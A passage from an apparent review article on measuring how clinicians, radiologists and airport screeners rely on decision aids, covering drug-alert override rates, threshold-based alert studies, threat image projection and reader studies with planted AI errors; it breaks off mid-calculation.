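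A more serious objection is that a judge's cases may influence one another. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the trial had only one judge, who saw the score in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might ignore a score that is available in only half the cases. Raji and Liu also model judges who respond less to the score as they see more high-risk warnings, and judges who respond less after seeing scores that turn out to be wrong. If real judges behave this way, the result depends partly on how many cases the researcher chooses to give a score and where the researcher sets the warning level. A court that shows the score in every case might then see a different effect.

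### Score thresholds

Many systems send an alert when a score reaches a cut-off. Patients just below and just above the cut-off should be nearly alike, so a sudden difference between them probably comes from the alert. Comparing these patients is called a regression discontinuity design. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* to study the Stanford alert, which went to a patient's nurse and physician when a risk score reached 65 out of 100.

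Among about 950 patients within seven points of the cut-off, the alert was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.8 to 20.1, and it included zero when the analysis extended to patients more than nine points from the cut-off. As a check, the researchers looked at patients whose scores nobody on the ward had seen and found no significant jump at the cut-off of 65.

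The Stanford alert also told staff to hold a short meeting and work through a checklist, so the result applies to the whole package. It doesn't show whether anyone relied on the score too much. Researchers could test whether unnecessary treatment jumps at the cut-off, but they would learn only about patients with scores near it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that someone must have stored the scores, and that researchers need a "fuzzy" version of the method where a score only informs a decision, because crossing the cut-off then doesn't guarantee the action.

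The jump can also come from the cases themselves. In Fogliato's experiment, a red marker appeared once the AI's confidence in a finding reached 60%. Among radiologists who saw the markers from the start, the likelihood of reporting a finding jumped 24 points at that threshold. It also jumped 11 points among those who answered before seeing the markers, and they hardly changed their answers afterward. So at least some of the jump probably reflected differences between the findings on either side of the threshold.

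Scores that change over time create a further difficulty. Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score during the stay, and acknowledged that an alert might affect later scores. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, shows how this could bias the result. Suppose a patient who reaches 65 would have gone on to 75, but the alert leads to treatment and the score falls. The patient's highest score is then 65, so the analysis compares a very sick person with people who peaked at 64 and were never in much danger. In one constructed example, where alerts lower later scores for half of the patients and raise them for the other half, a true 4-point reduction in risk appears as a 1-point increase. The usual check, for an unusual number of patients on one side of the cut-off, does not detect the problem. Hait did not reanalyse the Stanford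 data, so the paper identifies a risk in the method but does not show that the Stanford result is wrong. Using each patient's first score instead can solve the problem, provided early and late alerts have the same effect.

### System faults and disputed cases

Sometimes an aid breaks and shows people wrong output for a while, as happened with a child welfare risk score described in a later section. If researchers can reconstruct the correct output, they have something close to an experiment with planted errors, but with real cases and staff who don't know they are being tested. This works only if the fault affected cases more or less at random. It also shows only how people respond to one kind of error. Absurd scores are easy to notice, for example, so responses to them may reveal little about how people handle plausible mistakes. Researchers can use this method only when a fault happens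 to occur.

Another approach is to review cases where the person and the aid disagreed, using later test results or an expert panel to determine who was right. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in meetings where cancer specialists plan treatment, describes one study in which specialists reconsidered disputed cases with the AI's output visible. They changed their recommendation in about half of these cases, or roughly 15% of all cases. This is evidence that the AI influenced them, but it would be evidence of overreliance only if their original recommendations were better.

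Following up disputes also misses every case where the person and the aid made the same mistake. If a radiologist accepts a wrong "normal" result, there is no dispute to review. To catch these errors, a hospital would have to recheck a random sample of cases where the radiologist and the aid agreed, which is expensive when the condition is rare.

### Fictional weapons in airport luggage

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports stage them. In threat image projection, X-ray machines insert pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' real bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the machine immediately shows whether the item was fictional. A message also appears when the screener misses a fictional item, as Hofer and Schwaninger describe. After finding a fictional weapon, the screener examines the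 bag again without it. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

When airports show screeners fictional threats, they know that a threat was in the image, which ordinary logs don't record. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the fictional threats also did better in the covert tests. Each increase of one standard deviation in a screener's score on the fictional threats was associated with odds of success in the covert tests about 1.5 times as high.

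The projected fictional threats were too easy, however. Screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests but a higher share of the fictional threats. Performance on the fictional threats therefore predicted which screeners would do better, but not how many real weapons they would find. It took about 100 fictional threats per screener to rank people with modest reliability, and an average of 214 to reach the minimum reliability that Buser and colleagues recommend for decisions with consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining.

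Part of the reason may be that the pictures don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that about a third contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. Screeners may also come to recognise the pictures. Buser and colleagues found that detection of fictional threats rose over the four years they studied, but they could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the pictures. They also had no data on false alarms, so a screener who flagged everything would have scored well.

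Planting fictional threats among the items that screeners check can test whether laboratory findings hold at work. The Swiss security research centre CASRA (2018) reports a study in which screeners' detection of these threats fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. This resembles the laboratory finding that people monitor less well when they are busy.

But the machines in Buser's study had no automatic explosive detection, so this is evidence about vigilance, not reliance on an aid. Many newer scanners do mark possible explosives, though *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* notes that few studies have examined how screeners use such alerts. To measure omission errors directly, an airport could project images of bombs that the detector leaves unmarked, and compare how often screeners miss them with and without the detector. Combining threat projection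 with automatic detection is feasible, since Maguire and Dunn evaluated projection for the US aviation agency on a scanner that detects explosives automatically.

Planting fictional threats also changes the screener's job by making targets more common. Fictional weapons made up 2.9% of the images in Buser's study, whereas most screeners will never see a real bomb. People find rare targets harder to detect, and airports plant fictional ones partly to counteract this. A screener who regularly sees fictional bombs is therefore probably more alert than a radiologist or nurse whose aid is almost never tested.

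### When people use an algorithm repeatedly

Planted threats can show how well people perform, but not how months of using an aid have changed them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials and found that 75% took place in a laboratory or used vignettes, and only 19% examined whether the aid's effect changed with repeated use. The paper proposes measuring four effects separately. Suppose that on a given day, doctors who have never had the aid are right 70% of the time, those who get it for the first time that day 78%, those who have always had it 74%, and those who have always had it but lose it that day 66%.

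| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always had the aid, against never had it | 74 − 70 = +4 points |
| Immediate | First use today, against never had it | 78 − 70 = +8 points |
| Habituation | Always had the aid, against first use today | 74 − 78 = −4 points |
| Skilling | Lost the aid today, against never had it | 66 − 70 = −4 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that measured only the global effect would show a benefit of four points, but not that half of the initial benefit had disappeared. The negative skilling effect means doctors have become worse at working alone.

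Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four. Some people always have the aid, some never do, and others gain or lose it at randomly assigned times. This design separates habituation from changes that would have happened anyway, such as doctors gaining experience.

Randomizing each decision can't do this easily, and it may even get the global effect wrong. Imagine an aid that is right 80% of the time, and users who gradually become 20 points more likely to agree with it if they see it in every case. Agreeing with this aid makes a person right 80% of the time instead of 20%, so the extra agreement eventually adds 12 points to their accuracy. In a trial that shows the aid in only half the cases, the habit grows half as strong, and the trial misses six of those points. (The users in this example defer more without becoming any better at spotting errors, and still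 do better on average.)

The new design needs many more people. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, it needed about 175 decision-makers to give more accurate estimates of the global effect when habits changed strongly, and more than 3,600 when they changed weakly. The median trial in their review had 89. The design also assumes that colleagues don't influence one another and that the aid stays the same throughout, which rules out many systems based on language models.

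A negative habituation effect can result from either overreliance or people starting to ignore good advice. Wang and Baiocchi therefore also define "yielding" decisions, in which a person follows a recommendation they would have gone against had they not seen it. Researchers can't identify individual yielding decisions, but they can estimate how many there are. Suppose an aid raises agreement with its recommendations from 70% to 80% of decisions and accuracy from 70% to 72%. In every 100 decisions, people yielded 10 times for a net gain of two correct answers, so six yields must have corrected an error and the other four must have been overreliance, replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. This arithmetic works only if each decision has two options, researchers eventually learn the right answers, and nobody rejects a recommendation just because the aid made it.

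## Do overridden drug alerts contradict the laboratory?

Prescription warnings are among the decision aids clinicians see most often, and clinicians override most of them. In experiments, people who receive similar warnings usually follow them, including the wrong ones. Overreliance therefore appears to vanish, or even reverse, when the aid is part of a real job. Some of this reversal is genuine, but override logs and experiments mostly measure different things. Finding out how much of the conflict remains after a fair comparison takes some arithmetic.

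### What happens when an alert appears

Suppose a doctor orders a blood thinner. The prescribing software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function, using a database of rules. If a rule matches, a window interrupts the doctor, who can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert and carry on, sometimes after picking a reason from a list. (Some alerts are "hard stops", which make overriding very slow.)

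The alert rules often don't account for a patient's situation. When doctors in the intensive care units of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston switched a patient from one blood thinner to another, the software could warn them against giving both, because it still counted the old order as active. It also raised allergy alerts for acetaminophen when the patient's recorded allergy was to a pill that combined acetaminophen with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone.

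Many override rates are based on which button the doctor clicked, but a doctor may dismiss a warning and lower the dose later. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that counted clicks and also searched patients' charts for changes. Counting those changes raised the measured acceptance rate from 18% to 47%, from 26% to 41%, and from 40% to 66%. Override rates based on clicks can therefore greatly overstate how often doctors disregard the advice.

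Logs can also make doctors seem to follow alerts more often than they do. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who dropped an order after an alert later placed it again, so the study counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

The reasons clinicians record for overriding alerts aren't much help either. A common one is "will monitor", but Hussain and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of such cases. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, note that some reasons on the lists had nothing to do with drug interactions. With others, the clinician left the problem to a colleague, who often couldn't see the note.

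### How often doctors override

Most of the reviews cover alerts about interactions between two drugs. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an override rate of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). The newer estimate by O'Sullivan and colleagues is 79.8%, with an interval from 73.0% to 86.7%, so the two intervals barely overlap.

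Override rates vary so much that neither average describes a typical hospital very well, and there is no single field rate for a laboratory result to match. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, 2022) found override rates from 55% to 98% across 34 studies. In the 2024 analysis, I², the estimated share of variation among studies due to real differences rather than chance, was 100%.

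Some of the differences in override rates come from how overrides are counted. Two studies in Villa Zapata and colleagues' table cover what appears to be the same set of 24,849 alerts in Massachusetts, yet one reports that doctors overrode 60% and the other 55%. The largest study in the table, which covers about 3.1 million alerts at 10 American sites, reports an override rate of 91%, so high rates aren't confined to small samples. Researchers have also found high rates by watching prescribers directly instead of relying on software logs. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital and saw them override 69% of 199 alerts.

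### Were the doctors right to override?

Researchers judge whether an override was justified by having pharmacists or physicians check the patient's chart against criteria agreed in advance. An override may count as appropriate if, for example, the patient has already taken the same drugs together without trouble. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overrides, including two by Nanji and colleagues and one by Wong and colleagues in the Boston intensive care units.

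In Nanji's outpatient study, doctors overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of 600 overrides appropriate. In Nanji's hospital study, doctors overrode 73.3% of alerts, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. Staff in the intensive care units overrode 88.5%, and 81.6% of the 2,448 overrides that reviewers examined were appropriate. The averages hide large differences between types of alert:

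| Type of alert | Appropriate overrides, outpatients (Nanji) | Appropriate overrides, hospital inpatients (Nanji) | Appropriate overrides, intensive care (Wong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 92% | 96.5% | 83.4% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | Not studied |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% | 87.5% |

The kidney alerts are the most striking, because overriding them was nearly always a mistake in one study and nearly always sensible in another. Half of the kidney overrides in intensive care concerned electrolytes such as potassium, which the hospital's previous software had not flagged. The hospital had tailored that software over the years to reduce useless alerts, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold after it switched to a commercial system in 2015.

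The low figure for age alerts in intensive care, 14.3%, describes just 21 overrides, because staff there overrode only 2.3% of these alerts. When people accept nearly every alert of some type, the few they reject may well be mistakes, even though their overall response is good.

Poly and colleagues report that anywhere from 0% to 95% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts were appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care practices, found 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, although the researchers sampled them from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often.

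The overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate do seem to have been more dangerous to patients. In intensive care, a possible or definite drug injury followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. The people assessing the injuries did not know how the reviewers had classified the overrides. But there were only 56 injuries, and in 52 of them the drug was just a possible cause.

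### The same task in the laboratory

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient came with a list of three or eight drugs, one plainly dangerous for that patient and the rest safe. The software gave no alerts for three patients, correctly flagged the dangerous drug for another three, and for the last three missed the dangerous drug and falsely flagged a safe one. Students could open a standard drug reference from the alert.

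| Software | Prescribed the dangerous drug | Left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alert | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Missing alert and false alert | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students followed nearly two-thirds of the false alerts, and they missed many more dangerous drugs when the software failed to flag them than when they had no software. They did this although the researchers had told them to double-check everything. But the researchers had also told them that the alerts were "highly accurate".

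The result on missing alerts is hard to interpret because whenever the software missed a dangerous drug, it also warned about a harmless one. Some students may have stopped looking because they thought they had already found the problem. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the missing alert from the effect of the false one.

Lyell and colleagues also interrupted some students halfway through an order with a dose calculation, and made some cases more complex. Neither change affected how often students wrongly relied on the software, which counts against the general claim that workload increases deference. But the half-finished order stayed on the screen during the interruption, and students without alerts made about as many errors in the complex cases as in the simple ones, so the changes may not have added much workload.

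Practising doctors make similar errors. In an experiment by Goddard and colleagues, which Lyell and colleagues summarise, family doctors chose drugs for written cases and then saw a computer's advice. Wrong advice led some of them to switch from a correct choice to an incorrect one. Because the doctors chose before seeing the advice, these switches are clearer evidence of overreliance than Lyell's 64.3%, which includes a few students who would have left out the safe drug anyway.

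*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger trial, which tested advice about diagnosis. The researchers asked hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to decide whether patients in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

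According to a summary of *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. A model that the researchers had made systematically biased lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the loss. These results conflict with the idea that clinicians ignore computers, but not with the override logs, because the AI in this trial offered a diagnosis for a case the clinician was already thinking about, whereas a drug alert interrupts an order the doctor has already decided to place.

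### How much of the reversal survives

The obvious explanation for the gap between Lyell's students and working doctors is that real alerts are much more often wrong. Half of the alerts in Lyell's experiment were correct. The students went against about 8% of the correct alerts and 36% of the false ones, or roughly 22% overall. If only one alert in ten had been correct, and the students had responded to each kind in the same way, their override rate would have been

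(0.1 × 8%) + (0.9 × 36%) = about 33%

This is still far below 80% or 90%. Even if every alert had been false, the rate would have reached only 36%. So a low positive predictive value doesn't explain the gap just by making more of the alerts false. Doctors must also respond differently to the alerts they get, perhaps because they have learned how often these alerts are wrong, or because they know more about the patient than the software does. Dixon and colleagues' joystick experiment is a better guide than Lyell's because its participants knew that their aid often raised false alarms, and they went along with only 35% of them.

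Nanji's figures let us set limits on how differently doctors respond to right and wrong alerts. Of every 100 alerts in the hospital study, doctors overrode about 73, about 44 of them appropriately and 29 inappropriately, and accepted the other 27. Nobody checked whether those 27 alerts were right, but we can consider the two extremes, in which all of them were right or all were wrong.

If all 27 accepted alerts were sound, doctors rejected 29 of 56 sound alerts, or 52%. If some of the 27 were wrong, the share was higher. The same calculation shows that at least about 34% of sound alerts were rejected for the outpatients. Lyell's students rejected 8%. On this measure the reversal is real. Doctors in both studies underrelied on the alerts, rejecting a much larger share of sound ones than the students did.

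If all 27 accepted alerts were wrong, the hospital doctors would have followed 27 of 71 wrong alerts, or 38%, compared with 64% among the students. That is the maximum, so the hospital doctors followed wrong alerts less often than the students, and perhaps almost never. For the outpatients, the maximum is 63%, almost the same as the students' rate. An outpatient clinic where doctors override half of all alerts could therefore, in principle, have about the same rate of commission errors as the laboratory.

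These limits are rough because they treat the overrides that reviewers examined as typical, and clicks as final decisions. If many doctors dismissed an alert but then followed its advice, they rejected less good advice than the calculation suggests. The alerts also differed in severity. Every dangerous drug in Lyell's experiment was one doctors should avoid under all circumstances, while reviewers may call an override inappropriate over a much milder risk. Staff in the Boston study, much like the students, accepted nearly all of the age alerts, which concerned drugs that the software classed as contraindicated for older patients.

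Trials of real alerts also show that doctors don't ignore them altogether. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined seven randomized trials and one cohort study, covering 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds of the intended change in prescribing, though the confidence interval ran from 1.01 to 4.27. They did not significantly reduce harm from interactions (odds ratio 0.86, confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). This could be because doctors reject many useful alerts, or because the alerts mostly concern risks that rarely lead to harm.

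Electrocardiogram machines provide some direct evidence of commission errors in ordinary care. Like the AI in the Jabbour trial, they suggest a diagnosis, whereas drug alerts warn against a decision. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, cites a study of recordings that the computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners. A quarter is well below 64%, but the cases, the clinicians and the aid all differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much the effect shrinks.

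### Is it alert fatigue?

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people see so many irrelevant alerts that they dismiss all of them, including the important ones. If so, the aid's own false alarms would be causing the underreliance. But researchers have rarely said how to recognise alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Only three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate.

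A high override rate can't define alert fatigue, because an attentive doctor would also override most alerts if most were wrong. Ray and colleagues suggest that fatigue is more likely if people override all types of alert at similarly high rates. The Boston intensive care staff overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts and 2.3% of age alerts, so by this test they were not dismissing everything, though they may still have stopped reading the kidney alerts.

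Doctors who see more alerts seem to override more of them. Cho and colleagues, in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied alerts about drugs that are risky for people with weak kidneys. Clinicians who received 20 or fewer alerts over three years overrode an average of 70%, while the 40 who received more than 20 overrode 90.5%. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would specialists treating many patients who need these drugs despite the risk. Reviewers found only 29.4% of the sampled overrides appropriate, so good judgement does not fully explain them.

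Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a lasting drop from an earlier baseline in how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts, after accounting for other causes. Measuring this requires following the same clinicians over time and judging whether they were right to accept alerts as well as whether they were right to override them. Nobody has yet validated the measure.

There is little evidence about how clinicians' acceptance of alerts changes with experience. *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (2025) reviewed nine studies of family doctors' attitudes, mostly from interviews and focus groups. The doctors valued alerts as a safety net but complained about their number and accuracy. Some doubted themselves when they ignored an alert, and some worried that computer-generated recommendations would come to outweigh their training and experience. So the same doctors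 can feel pressure both to dismiss alerts and to obey them, but interviews can't establish which pressure grows stronger over the years.

### When the alert never comes

Override logs cover only the orders that triggered an alert, so they don't show how much doctors rely on the absence of one. A doctor might override 90% of alerts and still rely heavily on the software, assuming that a truly dangerous order would trigger an alert.

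Software failures offer one way to look for this. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues describe reminders that stopped working without anyone noticing. Such faults can last a long time when nobody is checking for them.

The fault in these cases could go unnoticed because everyone had come to depend on the reminder, or because nobody needed it. A doctor who orders the right test from memory has no reason to notice that the reminder has gone, so these cases don't prove that doctors made omission errors.

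The fault would suggest overreliance if patients received worse care during it than before the reminder existed. Suppose doctors ordered a yearly blood test for 60% of the relevant patients before the hospital introduced a reminder, 80% while it worked, and 50% after it failed. The fall from 80% to 60% is only the loss of the reminder's benefit. The further fall to 50% would suggest that doctors had stopped remembering the test for themselves, provided nothing else had changed. If the rate had settled at 60%, some patients would have missed tests because of the fault, but there would be no sign of overreliance.

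Even a clear case of this kind could not show how common omission errors are, because researchers learn only of the faults that somebody finds. It would also involve a reminder that had stopped appearing altogether, whereas Lyell's students used software that worked for some patients and failed for others, which is probably harder to notice. A hospital could find such errors only by auditing prescriptions that triggered no alert.

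## What do radiologists do in experiments with planted AI errors?

Unlike a drug alert, AI output in radiology usually appears while the radiologist is still interpreting the image, so it can influence the judgement as it forms. Several experiments have found that radiologists make more mistakes when the AI is wrong, but a much larger one found that they gave the AI's output too little weight. These results conflict less than they seem to because the studies differ so much in design.

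### How a reader study works

Reader studies use past images, so a wrong answer harms no patient. Researchers usually know the diagnosis from a biopsy or several years of follow-up.

Cancer is rare in screening, so researchers use sets of images with many more cancers than usual. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, standard reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, radiologists would have to read mammograms from about 15,000 women to find 75 cancers. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) used mammograms from 150 women, 75 of whom had cancer, according to HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography*. Using such sets may change how people read. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reading one had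 markedly higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the original screening assessments.

AI errors are also too rare to study in an ordinary sample, so researchers either plant errors by replacing the AI's output with something wrong or pick images that real software got wrong. The software's own errors are more realistic, but they may occur on images that are hard for people too. To find out how well radiologists do on those images without AI, researchers have them read each image twice, once with AI and once without, several weeks apart to let them forget the first reading.

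### Wrong categories on mammograms

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists thought an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated the system. Its interface, shown in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), included a heatmap. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

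| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Nearly 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced radiologists correctly graded two or three of the 12 images with wrong AI suggestions, and the most experienced graded five or six. When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well. A hospital where the AI is nearly always right might therefore not notice which of its radiologists depend on the AI.

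Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the least experienced group rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of 10 and their own grading at two. Someone with five months of practice who has just seen 10 correct suggestions in a row might reasonably defer to the system. This group was also the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high. If that carries over to the clinic, wrong advice should lead junior radiologists in particular to order unnecessary tests.

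The experiment is weaker evidence about the size of the effect. Nobody graded the images without AI, so we can't tell how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong on their own. Sánchez adds that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of clinical systems and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a response to advice in general.

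AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a newer experiment with planted errors, led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They read them first without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI, with at least a month between readings. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

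When the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before answering, they followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations. When they answered first, they still switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of these cases. Answering first therefore gave little protection, contrary to the general laboratory claim that it reduces deference. With heatmaps, both rates fell to about 17% or 18%, but the radiologists were seeing the images for the third time, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement.

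Pesapane's team say their results are evidence of the effect's direction and of whether design can change it, not of how often it happens in screening. The prediction for the clinic is that when the AI's category is slightly wrong, some radiologists will move a correct reading towards it, even if they read the image first.

### False aneurysms

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used errors that commercial AI software had made on its own. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, in 20 brain scans. On 10 of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In each session, they used the software for half of the scans.

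The three least experienced radiologists were all in their first year of neuroradiology. Without AI, they were certain there was no aneurysm at the spots the AI falsely marked in 19 of 30 readings. With AI, they were certain in seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of nine. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

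The software also helped the least experienced group, who found every real aneurysm with AI but only 69% without it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though this could be due to chance in such a small study. A hospital that introduced this software should therefore expect its junior radiologists to find more aneurysms and to send more healthy patients for scans. False alarms would be common, since only about 2% of people have an aneurysm.

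The experiment may make senior radiologists look more resistant to false alarms than they would be at work. Two participants said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons even if they doubted them, but reading old scans in an experiment carries no risk of a lawsuit. Many participants assumed that the manufacturer had made the software very sensitive, and worried little about aneurysms it might miss. Every scan in the set had at least one AI mark, so the study did not test what radiologists do when the software marks nothing.

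### Cancers that the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested 10 readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with commercial software that marked suspicious areas and scored them from 0 to 100. The researchers chose many images that the software had got wrong, with a missed cancer in 14 and a false alarm in another 14.

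On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. But on the 14 false alarms, their specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the software had put three false marks. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked something on it as suspicious without AI, but only two did with AI.

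It is odd that readers were less likely to raise a false alarm when the AI had placed false marks on the image. Those marks had scores of only 10 and 35, so the readers may have found the low numbers reassuring. The order of the readings could also explain the result. Everyone read without AI first, and if they recalled fewer women for further tests the second time for any reason, sensitivity would fall and specificity would rise, as they did.

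Eye-tracking gives some evidence that the readers searched less carefully. On the missed cancers, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib interprets this as reduced search effort and reports that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. But the set had only six normal images that the software had correctly left unmarked, too few to establish whether readers search less whenever the AI finds nothing.

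A narrower search can also be useful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, which didn't use planted errors, radiologists with AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. Searching this way could help when the AI marks the cancer but do harm when the cancer is elsewhere.

Taib's result predicts that radiologists in a clinic will find fewer of the cancers that their AI misses, but not that they will find fewer cancers overall. Suppose a programme has 100 cancers and the AI misses 10 of them. If the radiologists' sensitivity for those 10 fell from 71% to 39%, they would miss about three more. They could make up for this by finding three or four more of the 90 that the AI marks.

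### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The AI's predictions contained no planted errors and gave the probability of each abnormality instead of a category. The researchers varied whether a radiologist saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays with and without AI, usually at least two weeks apart.

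Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five chest specialists as the standard. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing the patient's clinical history did. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain.

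To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. Their model uses odds, so a probability of 25% becomes 1/3 (one chance for, three against):

final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

The strength of the evidence is how many times more common the AI's output is among patients with the abnormality than among those without it. A perfect reasoner who counted only what the AI added to the radiologist's own information would set the weights b and d to 1. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

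Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, which means odds of 1/9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 25% chance, or odds of 1/3. The AI also shows 25%. On its own, the AI's prediction triples the odds from 1/9 to 1/3, so the strength of its evidence is 3. But if the prediction is based on the same shadow, the radiologist has already counted that evidence, and the right estimate is still 25%.

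Someone who treated the AI's prediction as independent and gave it full weight would multiply 1/3 by 3 and get odds of 1, or 50%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the result is

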